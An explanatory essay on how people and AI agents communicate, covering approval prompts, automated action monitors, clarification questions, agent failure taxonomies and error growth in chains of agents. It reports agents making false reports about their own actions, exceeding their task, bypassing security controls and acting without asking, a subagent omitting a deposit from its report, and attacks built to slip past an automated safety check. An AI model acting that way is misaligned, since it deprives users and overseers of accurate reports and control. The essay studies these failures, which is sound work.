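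Shneiderman's 1997 judgment that natural language interfaces had failed was fair then but is wrong now. A later post by Explosion, a language software company, argued more narrowly that a typed command is like a click on a hidden button, since the program behind it still has a fixed set of functions. The post favored words for finding a nearby café with vegetarian food, but a web form for booking a flight to Australia. It made an exception for systems that turn instructions into code and run it, but advised against building them. Coding agents now work this way, but the objection still holds for precise choices, because a calendar on the screen leaves no doubt about which Friday someone means.

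### What people don't know to ask for

The psychologist Donald Norman described two gaps between people and the things they use. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to do what you want. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of understanding what the system did in response. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that both gulfs appear in everything from door handles to the newest technology.

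Language models narrow the first gulf, since people no longer have to find the right menu, but may widen the second because their output varies and takes work to check. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, add a third, the "gulf of envisioning", between what a person first has in mind and a prompt that will get a good result. They divide it into three gaps:

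- **Capability.** The person doesn't know what task to set that the model can do.
- **Instruction.** The person doesn't know how best to explain the task.
- **Intentionality.** The person doesn't know what output to expect.

Their example is the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor". The user may want five minutes of warm jokes for a best friend's retirement, but has to realise that the prompt should include these details. Older programs gave more help because their designers had already matched the buttons on the screen to what people might want.

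This is a good argument for visible controls. A slider marked "noise" would have reminded Nadia to mention her father's hearing, although a designer must first think of including one, as with the fields of a form.

### When a system should act unasked

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz tried to combine the two approaches. He built LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in a calendar entry for the user to correct. If it couldn't determine the day, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing.

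The rule behind LookOut compares the expected value of acting with that of waiting. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, and let u be the value of each outcome:

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

The system should act only if p is above the threshold p*, where the two values are equal. Solving for it gives:

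p* = cost of wrongly acting ÷ (cost of wrongly acting + cost of wrongly waiting)

The cost of wrongly acting is u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), and the cost of wrongly waiting is u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted).

Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and −3 if not, while waiting is worth 0 if the user wants the action and 1 if not. Acting wrongly is then 1 − (−3) = 4 worse than waiting, and waiting wrongly is 1 − 0 = 1 worse than acting, so the threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. At that probability, acting and waiting both have an expected value of 0.2. If an unwanted action is worth −9 instead of −3, acting wrongly is 10 worse than waiting and the threshold rises to 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91.

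If the user can easily undo the action, an unwanted one is worth 0 and the threshold falls to 0.5. A system can therefore do more without asking when its actions are reversible, which gives supporters of agents their own reason to want an undo button. The £80 deposit on Nadia's dinner was refundable until noon on Thursday, but she could get it back only if somebody told her about it in time, and the subagent's report left it out.

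Asking is a third option, usually better than an unwanted action but worse than simply doing what the user wanted. It creates two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and another between asking and acting.

Finding the numbers is harder than doing the arithmetic. LookOut offered one kind of service and learned from about 1,000 emails, half of them about scheduling. A general agent can take countless actions, and the harm they can do differs from person to person. Horvitz let users set the thresholds, but that doesn't help if the estimate of p is wrong. Nadia's subagent, for example, took the £60 limit as a fact, so it could have been very confident that she wanted the table.

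### Twelve questions for people and agents

Horvitz later worked on a list of what people and newer agents need to tell each other. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, set out twelve questions:

| Direction | Questions |
|---|---|
| Agent to user | What can the agent do? What is it about to do? What is it doing now? Did it cause any side effects? Did it achieve the goal? |
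| User to agent | What should the agent achieve? Which preferences should it respect? What should it do differently next time? |
| Both | How can the user check the agent's behaviour? How can the agent behave consistently? How much detail should it give? Which past interactions should it take into account? |

An agent can do well on one question and badly on another. In one invented case, an agent books the flight a user asked for but also signs them up for a credit card to get a better price. In another, an agent planning a holiday on a tight budget emails the user's boss to ask for a raise.

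The question about detail is the hardest for supporters of direct control. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that deletes old files without asking, including important project documents. Another manages a person's social media and reports every small change, so its user overlooks the one notice that matters, about a post moved to the same time as a sensitive event. They recommend that agents get permission for actions that are expensive, irreversible or likely to go against the user's preferences, and perhaps go ahead with the rest. This works only if people pay attention when an agent asks.

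### Do people read approval prompts?

People asked to approve an AI agent's actions mostly fail to stop dangerous ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

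An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also making this "auto mode" the default, so it had a product change to justify. Even so, the gap is too large for these factors to explain easily. But even after improvements, the automated check missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to get past it.

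Part of the trouble is that most approval prompts display only a raw command on a single line, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The latter paper examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

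Offering users better choices in permission prompts can help. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. When a new system offered them narrower permissions, they chose these 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary design. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action. One software worker interviewed for that study had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the worker couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Refusing a request may therefore stop one command without stopping what the agent was trying to do.

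### Rules made in advance

If people tire of approval prompts, they could decide once and let software apply the decision. Ting Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

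The group with rules blocked about 40% of the seven unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided everything and 53.9% for the group with the model. Most participants had used their rules to put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, while the group that decided everything approved 40.3%. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

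Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might want $12 insurance that nobody had mentioned. The comparison is also imperfect because Yan added some people to the rules group without random assignment, and members of that group saw only the actions they had marked "ask". But the model in the second group had flagged all seven unrequested actions, and people still approved 46.1% of them. This kind of automatic screening protects people only if they act on its warnings. Anthropic's version instead blocks the risky action, and Claude then looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

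### Reviewing plans and interrupting work

People seem to think harder about plans than about single commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of permission requests. People can also improve a plan, though they don't always do so.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people. Some could edit an agent's plan, some could step in as the agent carried it out, and others could do both or neither. The six tasks were everyday ones, including payments and travel bookings. Three of the plans were already perfect, and editing lowered their average scores from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. On one flawed plan, which combined two actions in a single step, editing raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%.

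Stepping in later helped most with a travel task. The plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could intervene at that point succeeded 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. People could not have found this problem by checking the plan, because the agent made the mistake only when choosing an itinerary.

Depending on the group and the task, only 3% to 27% of participants distrusted a flawed plan, and being able to edit it made no clear difference. Taking part in both stages also increased their mental effort. Today's agents write better plans than the agents in this study did, so people have fewer errors to fix and a greater chance of making a plan worse by editing it.

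Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps than beginners but interrupted the agent more often. They let the agent work and stopped it when something looked wrong. Staying in control this way takes less effort than approving every step, but it works only if the person is watching and the agent hasn't already done something irreversible.

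### How much control to keep

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as they give up more control. They rank systems by how much a model decides, from programs in which its output does not affect what the program does next to agents that write and run their own code without fixed limits. They oppose building the last kind. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People compared other warning systems and found that there was no attack.

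The usual reply is that supervising every step removes the benefit of delegating. He et al. acknowledge this, noting that people introduce AI to reduce their workload. One prompt can set off more than a hundred actions in Claude Code, so a person who checked them all would have little time for other work. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests than others, although this may be because the most productive programmers adopted it first.

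This is a strong argument against having a person approve every action, but Mitchell and colleagues ask instead for limits on what an agent can do, and a limit can work without anyone watching. Claude Code's automated check, for example, is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The experiments on prompts support such limits because they show that a safeguard gives people little protection when it relies on their attention a hundred times a day.

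Requiring Nadia's approval before her assistant spent money would have been enough to stop the deposit for her dinner. She would have received a single request to pay £80 for a table costing £58 a head before drinks, and she would probably have read it and refused. If the price had suited her, she would probably have paid, because the request didn't mention the noise.

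## How often instructions are misread, and when agents should ask

An approval prompt lets a user stop a payment, but it doesn't help an agent understand that by "nice" the user meant quiet. People who favour ordinary language consider such misreadings a minor problem, since capable models usually work out what someone means. People who prefer forms or buttons think loose wording causes much of the trouble with agents. Recent experiments partly support both views. Models seldom misunderstand a short, complete question, but they do badly when a request leaves out something important, and they rarely ask for the missing information.

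### Predicting a misreading

Yang and colleagues, who model each exchange as a chain from intent to message to inferred task to action, tried to estimate the chance of a misreading before a message goes out. They define "prospective interpretation risk" as the probability that the receiver infers a different task from the one the sender meant:

risk = P(inferred task ≠ intended task | message, intended task, sender's context, receiver)

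The estimate comes from a multiple-choice probe in which the receiver picks the description that best matches the message. Each receiver took the probe six times per question, with the wording and the order of options varied. It answered the actual question in a separate call, so the probe measures how often a model picks the wrong description, not which task it infers while answering.

The five experiments used trivia questions, 6,629 of them in the main test set, and five modest-sized open-weight models. On average, the models picked the wrong description 4.4% of the time, with rates ranging from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron. Much of Nemotron's high rate came from the format of the test. Nemotron chose wrongly 24.5% of the time when the right description was last on the list, but less than 5% of the time when it came earlier.

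The models answered wrongly far more often than they misread the task. In 56.4% of cases a model identified the task correctly but answered the question wrongly, and in about 3% it got both wrong. Small models often can't answer obscure trivia, so this gap would be narrower for tasks within their ability.

In the second experiment, a small program learned to predict the probe error for each new message. Adding the receiving model's identity as an input cut the program's calibration error by 68%, from 0.032 to 0.010. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual rates. For example, a prediction of 5% for a group of messages is well calibrated if the receiver misreads 5% of them. Most of the improvement came from accounting for differences in the models' overall error rates. The added input barely helped identify which messages a given model would misread.

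A sender may not know which model will receive its message, so the third experiment tested whether a program could identify the model from its past answers. Given 20 answers, the program picked the right model from five candidates 29% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

In the fourth experiment, which produced the most useful result, the system looked for features of a message that tend to go with errors, had a model rewrite the message without them, and sent the version with the lowest predicted risk. This cut probe errors on 1,579 new questions by 44%, from 4.16% to 2.31%. General rewriting for clarity lowered them only to 3.85%. In 97% of the messages it changed, the system kept the question and added a line stating the expected output, such as "Give the name of the person." This helped all five models, so telling the system which one would read the message made almost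 no difference. Wrong answers fell by only one percentage point, from 59.3% to 58.3%.

In the last experiment, the sender could ask the receiver a test question before choosing between rewritten messages. The probe error rate was 3.84% when the sender didn't ask, and perfect knowledge of the receiver would have lowered it only to 3.77%. A rule of asking only when the answer might change the choice of message led the sender to ask 18% of the time and lowered the rate to 3.79%. Asking every time required more questions and lowered it only to 3.80%.

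Yang and colleagues also tested whether the probe's results were related to the models' behaviour. For four of the models, answers addressed the intended task 95.3% of the time with the original messages and 96.7% with the full system, so fewer probe errors went with better reading. In a stricter test, where models had to choose an operation on a table, the probe predicted their choices slightly worse than assuming that they always understood.

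Loose wording does little harm in a short question with one likely meaning, and a line about the expected output prevents much of that harm. The probe is less informative about requests like Nadia's because it lists the intended task among the options. An option that read "a quiet restaurant at no more than £40 a head" would have given her assistant the details her message left out.

### What a question is worth

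Querying helped so little in the last experiment because an answer is useful only if it can change what the sender does. In an invented example, a sender can write message A or message B to a receiver that is equally likely to be one of two types.

| | Type 1 misreads it | Type 2 misreads it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Message B | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A sender who doesn't know the type should choose B, which has a 20% chance of being misread. A sender who knows the type should send A to Type 1 and B to Type 2, which lowers the average chance of a misreading to (10% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 15%.

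value of knowing = lowest average risk − average of each type's lowest risk = 20% − 15% = 5 points

If a misreading costs £40 to put right, reducing the chance of one by five percentage points saves £2 on average. A query is worth making only if it costs less than that, including any fee and the value of the delay and the other side's time.

A query is worth less if its answers are unreliable. Suppose the answer is right 80% of the time. When the answer is Type 1, the sender chooses A and faces a risk of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. When it is Type 2, the sender chooses B and faces 20%. The average is 18%, so the query now lowers the risk by only two points, which is worth 80p. If the answer is right only two thirds of the time, the query is worth nothing, because even when the answer is Type 1, A carries a 20% risk, the same as B.

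Large differences between receivers don't guarantee that a query is worthwhile. If Type 2 misread A only 15% of the time, A would be the better message for both types, so learning the type would not change the sender's choice. Likewise, learning the receiver's type would not have changed the decision about whether to add the line about the expected output.

The same reasoning applies to asking a user questions, and Horvitz's threshold for acting unasked compares expected outcomes in a similar way. Nadia's assistant would have had no reason to ask about noise if every available restaurant had been quiet. If half had been loud, a ten-second question could have saved her father's birthday dinner, but the assistant would first have had to realise that noise might matter.

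### What users complain about

Trivia questions can't measure how often misread instructions spoil real work. To build MANDATE, a taxonomy of agent failures, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts published in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories in seven groups.

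| Group | Share | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress 15.4%, wasting resources 9.1%, stopping too early 4.5% |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Breaking an explicit instruction 13.0%, departing from the expected course 11.5%, making an unwanted plan 1.8%, not adapting to events 0.5% |
| False reports | 17.3% | About its own actions 10.3%, the state of files or systems 3.2%, its tools 3.1%, its sources 0.8% |
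| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Going beyond the task 7.5%, acting without asking 4.2%, bypassing security 1.3%, asking needlessly 1.2%, leaving its role 0.8%, misusing subagents 0.6% |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Overconfidence 3.6%, giving in to the user 1.4%, flattery or excessive apology 1.3%, overrating its own work 0.5% |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Meeting the test but missing the point | 1.9% | A single category |

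None of the table's categories isolates misreading, so the table doesn't give a rate for it. An agent that breaks an explicit instruction may have misunderstood it, forgotten it or prioritized something else. Going beyond the task could also be a misreading, but idling for an hour probably isn't. The table does suggest that loose wording is only one of several major complaints. Users complained more than three times as often about agents that acted without asking as about agents that asked needlessly.

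These are shares of complaints, and they may differ a lot from how often each failure happens. People are more likely to post about frustrating or unusual events. Most of the posts about failures came from communities devoted to coding agents, including 1,989 from the one for Claude. Mittal and colleagues also excluded cases in which an agent wasn't able to do the job, and their classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers marked. The share of complaints about instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months, which fits the impression that newer models follow instructions better, though it could also have fallen because other complaints grew.

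The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users to learn how common the failures are. Each user read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced each failure. The categories' ranking by how commonly users had experienced them was unrelated to their ranking on Reddit. When asked to recall a failure before reading the scenarios, only about half of the users described a specific one. Nobody mentioned flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it.

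The users expected more severe failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between their ratings of severity and ease of noticing. They rated bypassing security controls and exposing private information as the most severe. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, and their expectations may not match what they would notice in practice. Still, the pattern is a reason to worry about relying on users to catch misreadings. Users who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing their instructions, which made up 36% of their remedies.

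### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Nadia mentioned her sister's diet a week before she asked for the dinner. People often give information bit by bit, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests how this affects a model's work. It splits 600 complete instructions into short pieces, covering six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database or solving an arithmetic problem. In one problem, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the details one at a time in later messages. Another language model plays the user.

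The 15 models performed 39% worse on average when the information was spread over several messages. They kept 95% of their original performance when the same pieces arrived as a list in a single message, so splitting up the information did little harm by itself. Performance also fell for the two models tested with an instruction spread over just two messages.

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times, which allowed them to separate a model's ability from its consistency. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of the scores, and inconsistency by the gap between the 90th and the 10th:

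unreliability = 90th percentile score − 10th percentile score

Ability fell by only 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. In good runs, a model waited for the details or corrected itself, but in bad runs it guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and kept building on that answer after the user had supplied the facts. Making the models' output less random did little to reduce the unreliability.

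Reminders helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% with the split instructions, 76.6% when a final message repeated everything the user had said, and 93.0% when it had the complete instruction from the start. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that a rerun on newer models found a smaller average loss of 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Laban and colleagues suspect that real losses are larger, because their simulated users never changed their minds. But real users may notice a wrong assumption and object to it, which the simulated users were not meant to do.

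Researchers disagree about why models do worse when instructions are spread over several messages. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users say and what models take them to mean, and argues that larger models alone won't close it. It proposes a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) had small models learn from their own answers to the complete instructions. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance when the information came in pieces. This suggests that the loss isn't a basic limit of the models and that training can correct it without a larger model or a rewriter.

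These results also point to an advantage of handoffs. An orchestrator that gathers a long conversation into one complete brief gives its subagent the kind of instruction that models handle best. The Decoder relays similar advice for users, who can ask the model to summarise all their requests and then start a new conversation from the summary. Nadia's assistant could have written a complete brief, but it left out her sister's diet and made up a budget.

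### Do agents ask?

In conversation, people stop to clear up a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, according to research cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026). They do so less often when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. Agents would therefore need to ask for clarification more often, but tests from 2026 show that they usually proceed without asking.

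Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, one complete and six with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary in one version, while another version named the file but not what to do with it. The team ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four kinds of scaffolding, with 20,160 runs in total. An agent succeeded only if it finished the task and kept to all the constraints in the complete version, including any it had not seen.

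| Version | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
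| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The scoring makes some of these failures almost inevitable, since an agent can't reliably follow a rule that nobody has told it. But with the complete version, agents kept to the constraints 98.7% of the time. They follow limits well when someone writes them down, so a user with time for only one extra sentence should probably use it to say what the agent must not do. An agent that breaks an unstated limit can hand over a finished job that looks fine, which is harder to notice than the unfinished work left by an unclear goal.

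Agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with incomplete instructions in three of the scaffoldings, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. How often agents asked depended more on the scaffolding than on the model. Nobody answered their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would have nearly tripled success when the goal was missing, but barely changed it when the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about constraints.

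In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vague instructions for maintaining software systems, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Across five combinations of agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because of phrases such as "the old one", which could refer to several things. Warnings that a mistake would affect a shared live system barely made the agents less willing to act.

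Only one of the 32 versions was fully explicit, and the researchers had switched off requests for approval. The rates therefore describe agents that work alone from mostly vague instructions, and are little evidence of how often ordinary instructions go wrong. These conditions less easily explain why the warnings had little effect. If an agent weighs the burden of asking against the harm of a mistake, it should ask more often when a mistake would do serious harm.

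In other tests, agents do get answers. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions, and a tool for asking a simulated person questions. The tool answered only questions about a real gap. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

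| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

An agent had to find every gap to complete a task, so the results understate how well agents asked questions. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61.2% of the gaps in the database tasks. If an agent has a 60% chance of finding each gap and a task has four, it finds them all 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time. Three independent attempts would raise the chance of finding all four at least once to about 34%, close to Claude's 39.3%.

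Trinh and colleagues also penalise needless questions. They combine recall, the share of gaps that an agent asks about, with precision, the share of its questions that concern a real gap:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, for a combined score of 14.5%. Claude had the best score in the study, 57.5% on database tasks. GPT-5.4 asked too few questions, while Gemini asked many broad questions about the databases.

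Asking every question at the start would not have solved the problem. In the database tasks, Claude found 11% of the gaps when it saw only the task description and 61% when it could explore the database. Nadia's assistant could hardly have asked about the deposit on Tuesday, before anyone had contacted the restaurant.

Several of these models are no longer among the best. Developers can also train agents to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on their score. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and what it learned on one kind of task carried over to the other. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) concludes from earlier tests that letting agents ask questions recovers only part of the performance lost to incomplete instructions.

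### Asking with a statistical guarantee

In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind designed KnowNo, a rule with a mathematical guarantee for when a robot should ask. For example, someone might tell a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model lists possible next steps as multiple-choice options and assigns a probability to each.

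KnowNo sets its threshold from practice cases in which people have marked the right option. For each case, it calculates how far the model's probability for that option fell short of 1:

score = 1 − p(right option)

Suppose there are 99 practice cases and the robot should succeed at least 90% of the time. KnowNo sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the plastic bowl gets 0.5 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks. If the person says "the plastic bowl" and that option gets 0.9, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

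This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the right option stays on the list at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor. Poor probabilities leave more options on the list, so the robot asks more questions. The guarantee is an average over many instructions, so the rate for a particular instruction may be lower, and it holds only if new instructions resemble the practice cases. Success also depends on the person giving the right answer and the robot carrying it out properly.

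The rule suits choosing between two bowls in a kitchen better than managing someone's email and bank account. A developer would need practice cases that resemble the requests people might make in the future. The right option also has to be on the list. KnowNo includes "an option not listed here", but a model that doesn't detect an unstated constraint is unlikely to give that option a high probability. The same weakness kept agents in AM-Bench from asking about missing constraints.

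### What would settle the question

How many failures incomplete instructions cause in practice depends on how often real requests leave out something important, which none of these studies measured. On AM-Bench, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with complete instructions and 19.7% of the time on average across the six incomplete versions, a drop of 56.8 points. Since agents failed 23.5% of the time even with complete instructions, incomplete wording would cause more failures than everything else combined only if more than 41% of requests (23.5 ÷ 56.8) had gaps as serious as these.

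That share falls as agents become more capable. If they succeeded 95% of the time with complete instructions but still only 19.7% of the time with gaps, wording would become the main cause of failure once about 7% of requests had such gaps (5 ÷ 75.3). Better models may also get better at guessing what is missing or asking about it, which would raise the figure again. Even so, improving models may be a reason to care more about loose wording, because misunderstandings make up a larger share of failures when there are fewer execution errors.

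A convincing study would use real requests from people who later judge the results. Before seeing any results, each person would answer a detailed questionnaire about what they want. Agents would do each task twice, once from the original request alone and once with the questionnaire answers added. The difference in success rates would measure how much loose wording hurts performance, and the failures that remained with the answers included would mostly be execution errors. In a third run, agents could ask the person questions, with a penalty for each minute of the person's time.

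Two papers cover parts of such a study. *LHAW* (2026) measures how much each question improves an agent's performance and what happens when the agent thinks that questions are expensive. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) mixes complete household instructions with ones that lack an object or a place, so it can detect both needless questions and failures to ask. But in both studies the researchers removed the information themselves, whereas Nadia left out her father's hearing because she didn't think of it.

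## Whether errors grow or shrink from one agent to the next

Nadia's agents invented a £60 budget and passed the mistake along a short chain. When work passes through five or ten agents, people often expect small mistakes to accumulate, as in the game of telephone, where each player whispers to the next what they think they heard.

A relay chain is a sequence of agents in which each works from the previous agent's message. Error propagation refers to whether later agents repeat a mistake, build on it or correct it. Experiments have found all three outcomes, mostly because they differed in the instructions they gave the agents and in what the agents could check a message against.

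### The arithmetic of small losses

Suppose each handoff loses a share e of what the first sender meant. The first handoff then preserves 1 − e, the second preserves the same share of what is left, and so on. After k handoffs:

share lost = 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

A small loss at each handoff can add up to a large one over a long chain. If e, the share lost at each handoff, is 3%, five handoffs lose 14.1% and ten lose 26.3%. If e is 10%, ten handoffs lose 65.1%.

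The formula assumes that every handoff loses the same share of details and that no agent restores anything an earlier one lost. It also assumes that losses are independent, so a detail that has survived four handoffs is as likely to disappear at the fifth as any other detail was at the first. Independence is doubtful, because if agents tend to drop unusual details, most of those will disappear in the first message and the rest will be easier to keep. The assumption that agents restore nothing fails whenever an agent can look up the original request or notices that two facts conflict.

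### When later agents never see the question

The steepest decline appears in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), which tested chains of GPT-4.1-mini agents on 200 multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

| Agents in the chain | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
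| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

A second model, o4-mini, fell from 89.9% alone to 37.0% in a chain of three.

These figures don't follow the compounding formula. A single agent scored 65.7 points above guessing and a pair scored 16.2 points above it, so the first handoff removed three quarters of the advantage. If the second handoff had removed the same share of what remained, a chain of three would have scored about 29%, but it scored 43.5%, slightly more than the pair.

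The instructions explain why the first handoff did so much harm. Ao and colleagues told the first agent to write two or three paragraphs about what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge it involved, without answering it. They did not require it to copy out the answer options. Each later agent saw only the message before its own, and the last one had to choose A, B, C or D. If the first agent left out the question and options, even a last agent that knew the subject would struggle to choose the right letter.

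The collapse therefore shows what happens when agents in a chain lose track of the task. This can also happen in real systems, but a designer can usually prevent it by sending the original question with each message.

In another version, the first agent sent its estimate of the probability that each of the four options was right. On 50 of the questions, chains of three agents scored 75.2% this way, compared with 58.1% for chains that wrote prose. Ao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more structured message. But an agent has to work out an answer before it can estimate those probabilities, and the first agent in the prose version was not allowed to answer. The two versions therefore differed in the first agent's task as well as in the message format.

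Their mathematical result is more general. Let Y be the right answer, M₀ the information the chain starts with, and M₁, M₂ and so on the messages. If each agent sees only the previous message, the total loss for an ideal reader is:

total loss = I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + …

Each term measures how much information about the answer is lost from one message to the next. A term is zero when an agent passes on everything relevant, and it can't be negative. Extra handoffs therefore never improve on what an ideal reader could do with the original material. Real models are not ideal readers, so a second look at the same text can still catch a mistake that the first missed.

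New information removes this limit. On questions about 200 invented entities, a single agent scored 24.3% from memory and 82.7% with a lookup tool. Similarly, a reviewer that runs a test or queries a database can add information that it could not get by rereading.

### What "linear growth" means

In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied a related kind of chain, in which one agent makes a series of tool calls and each may depend on the earlier answers. They predict that the running total of distortion grows in a straight line, which does not mean that each answer is worse than the last.

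Each answer receives a distortion score between 0 and 1. The score combines missing or wrong facts with a measure of how far the answer's meaning lies from that of the correct facts. Adding up the scores for T calls gives the cumulative distortion:

D(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, cumulative distortion rose by about 0.5 per call, reaching 5.26 after ten calls for Qwen2-7B. The rise was linear, so the tenth answer was about as distorted as the first.

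The proof uses a martingale, a sequence in which the best prediction of the next value is the current one. Here the sequence consists of forecasts of the final total, revised after each call. Fan and colleagues assume that an answer's influence on later answers fades at every step. One answer can then change the forecast by no more than some fixed amount c, and a standard inequality limits how far the total can rise above its expected value:

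excess over the expected total ≤ c × √(2T × ln(1/η)), with probability at least 1 − η

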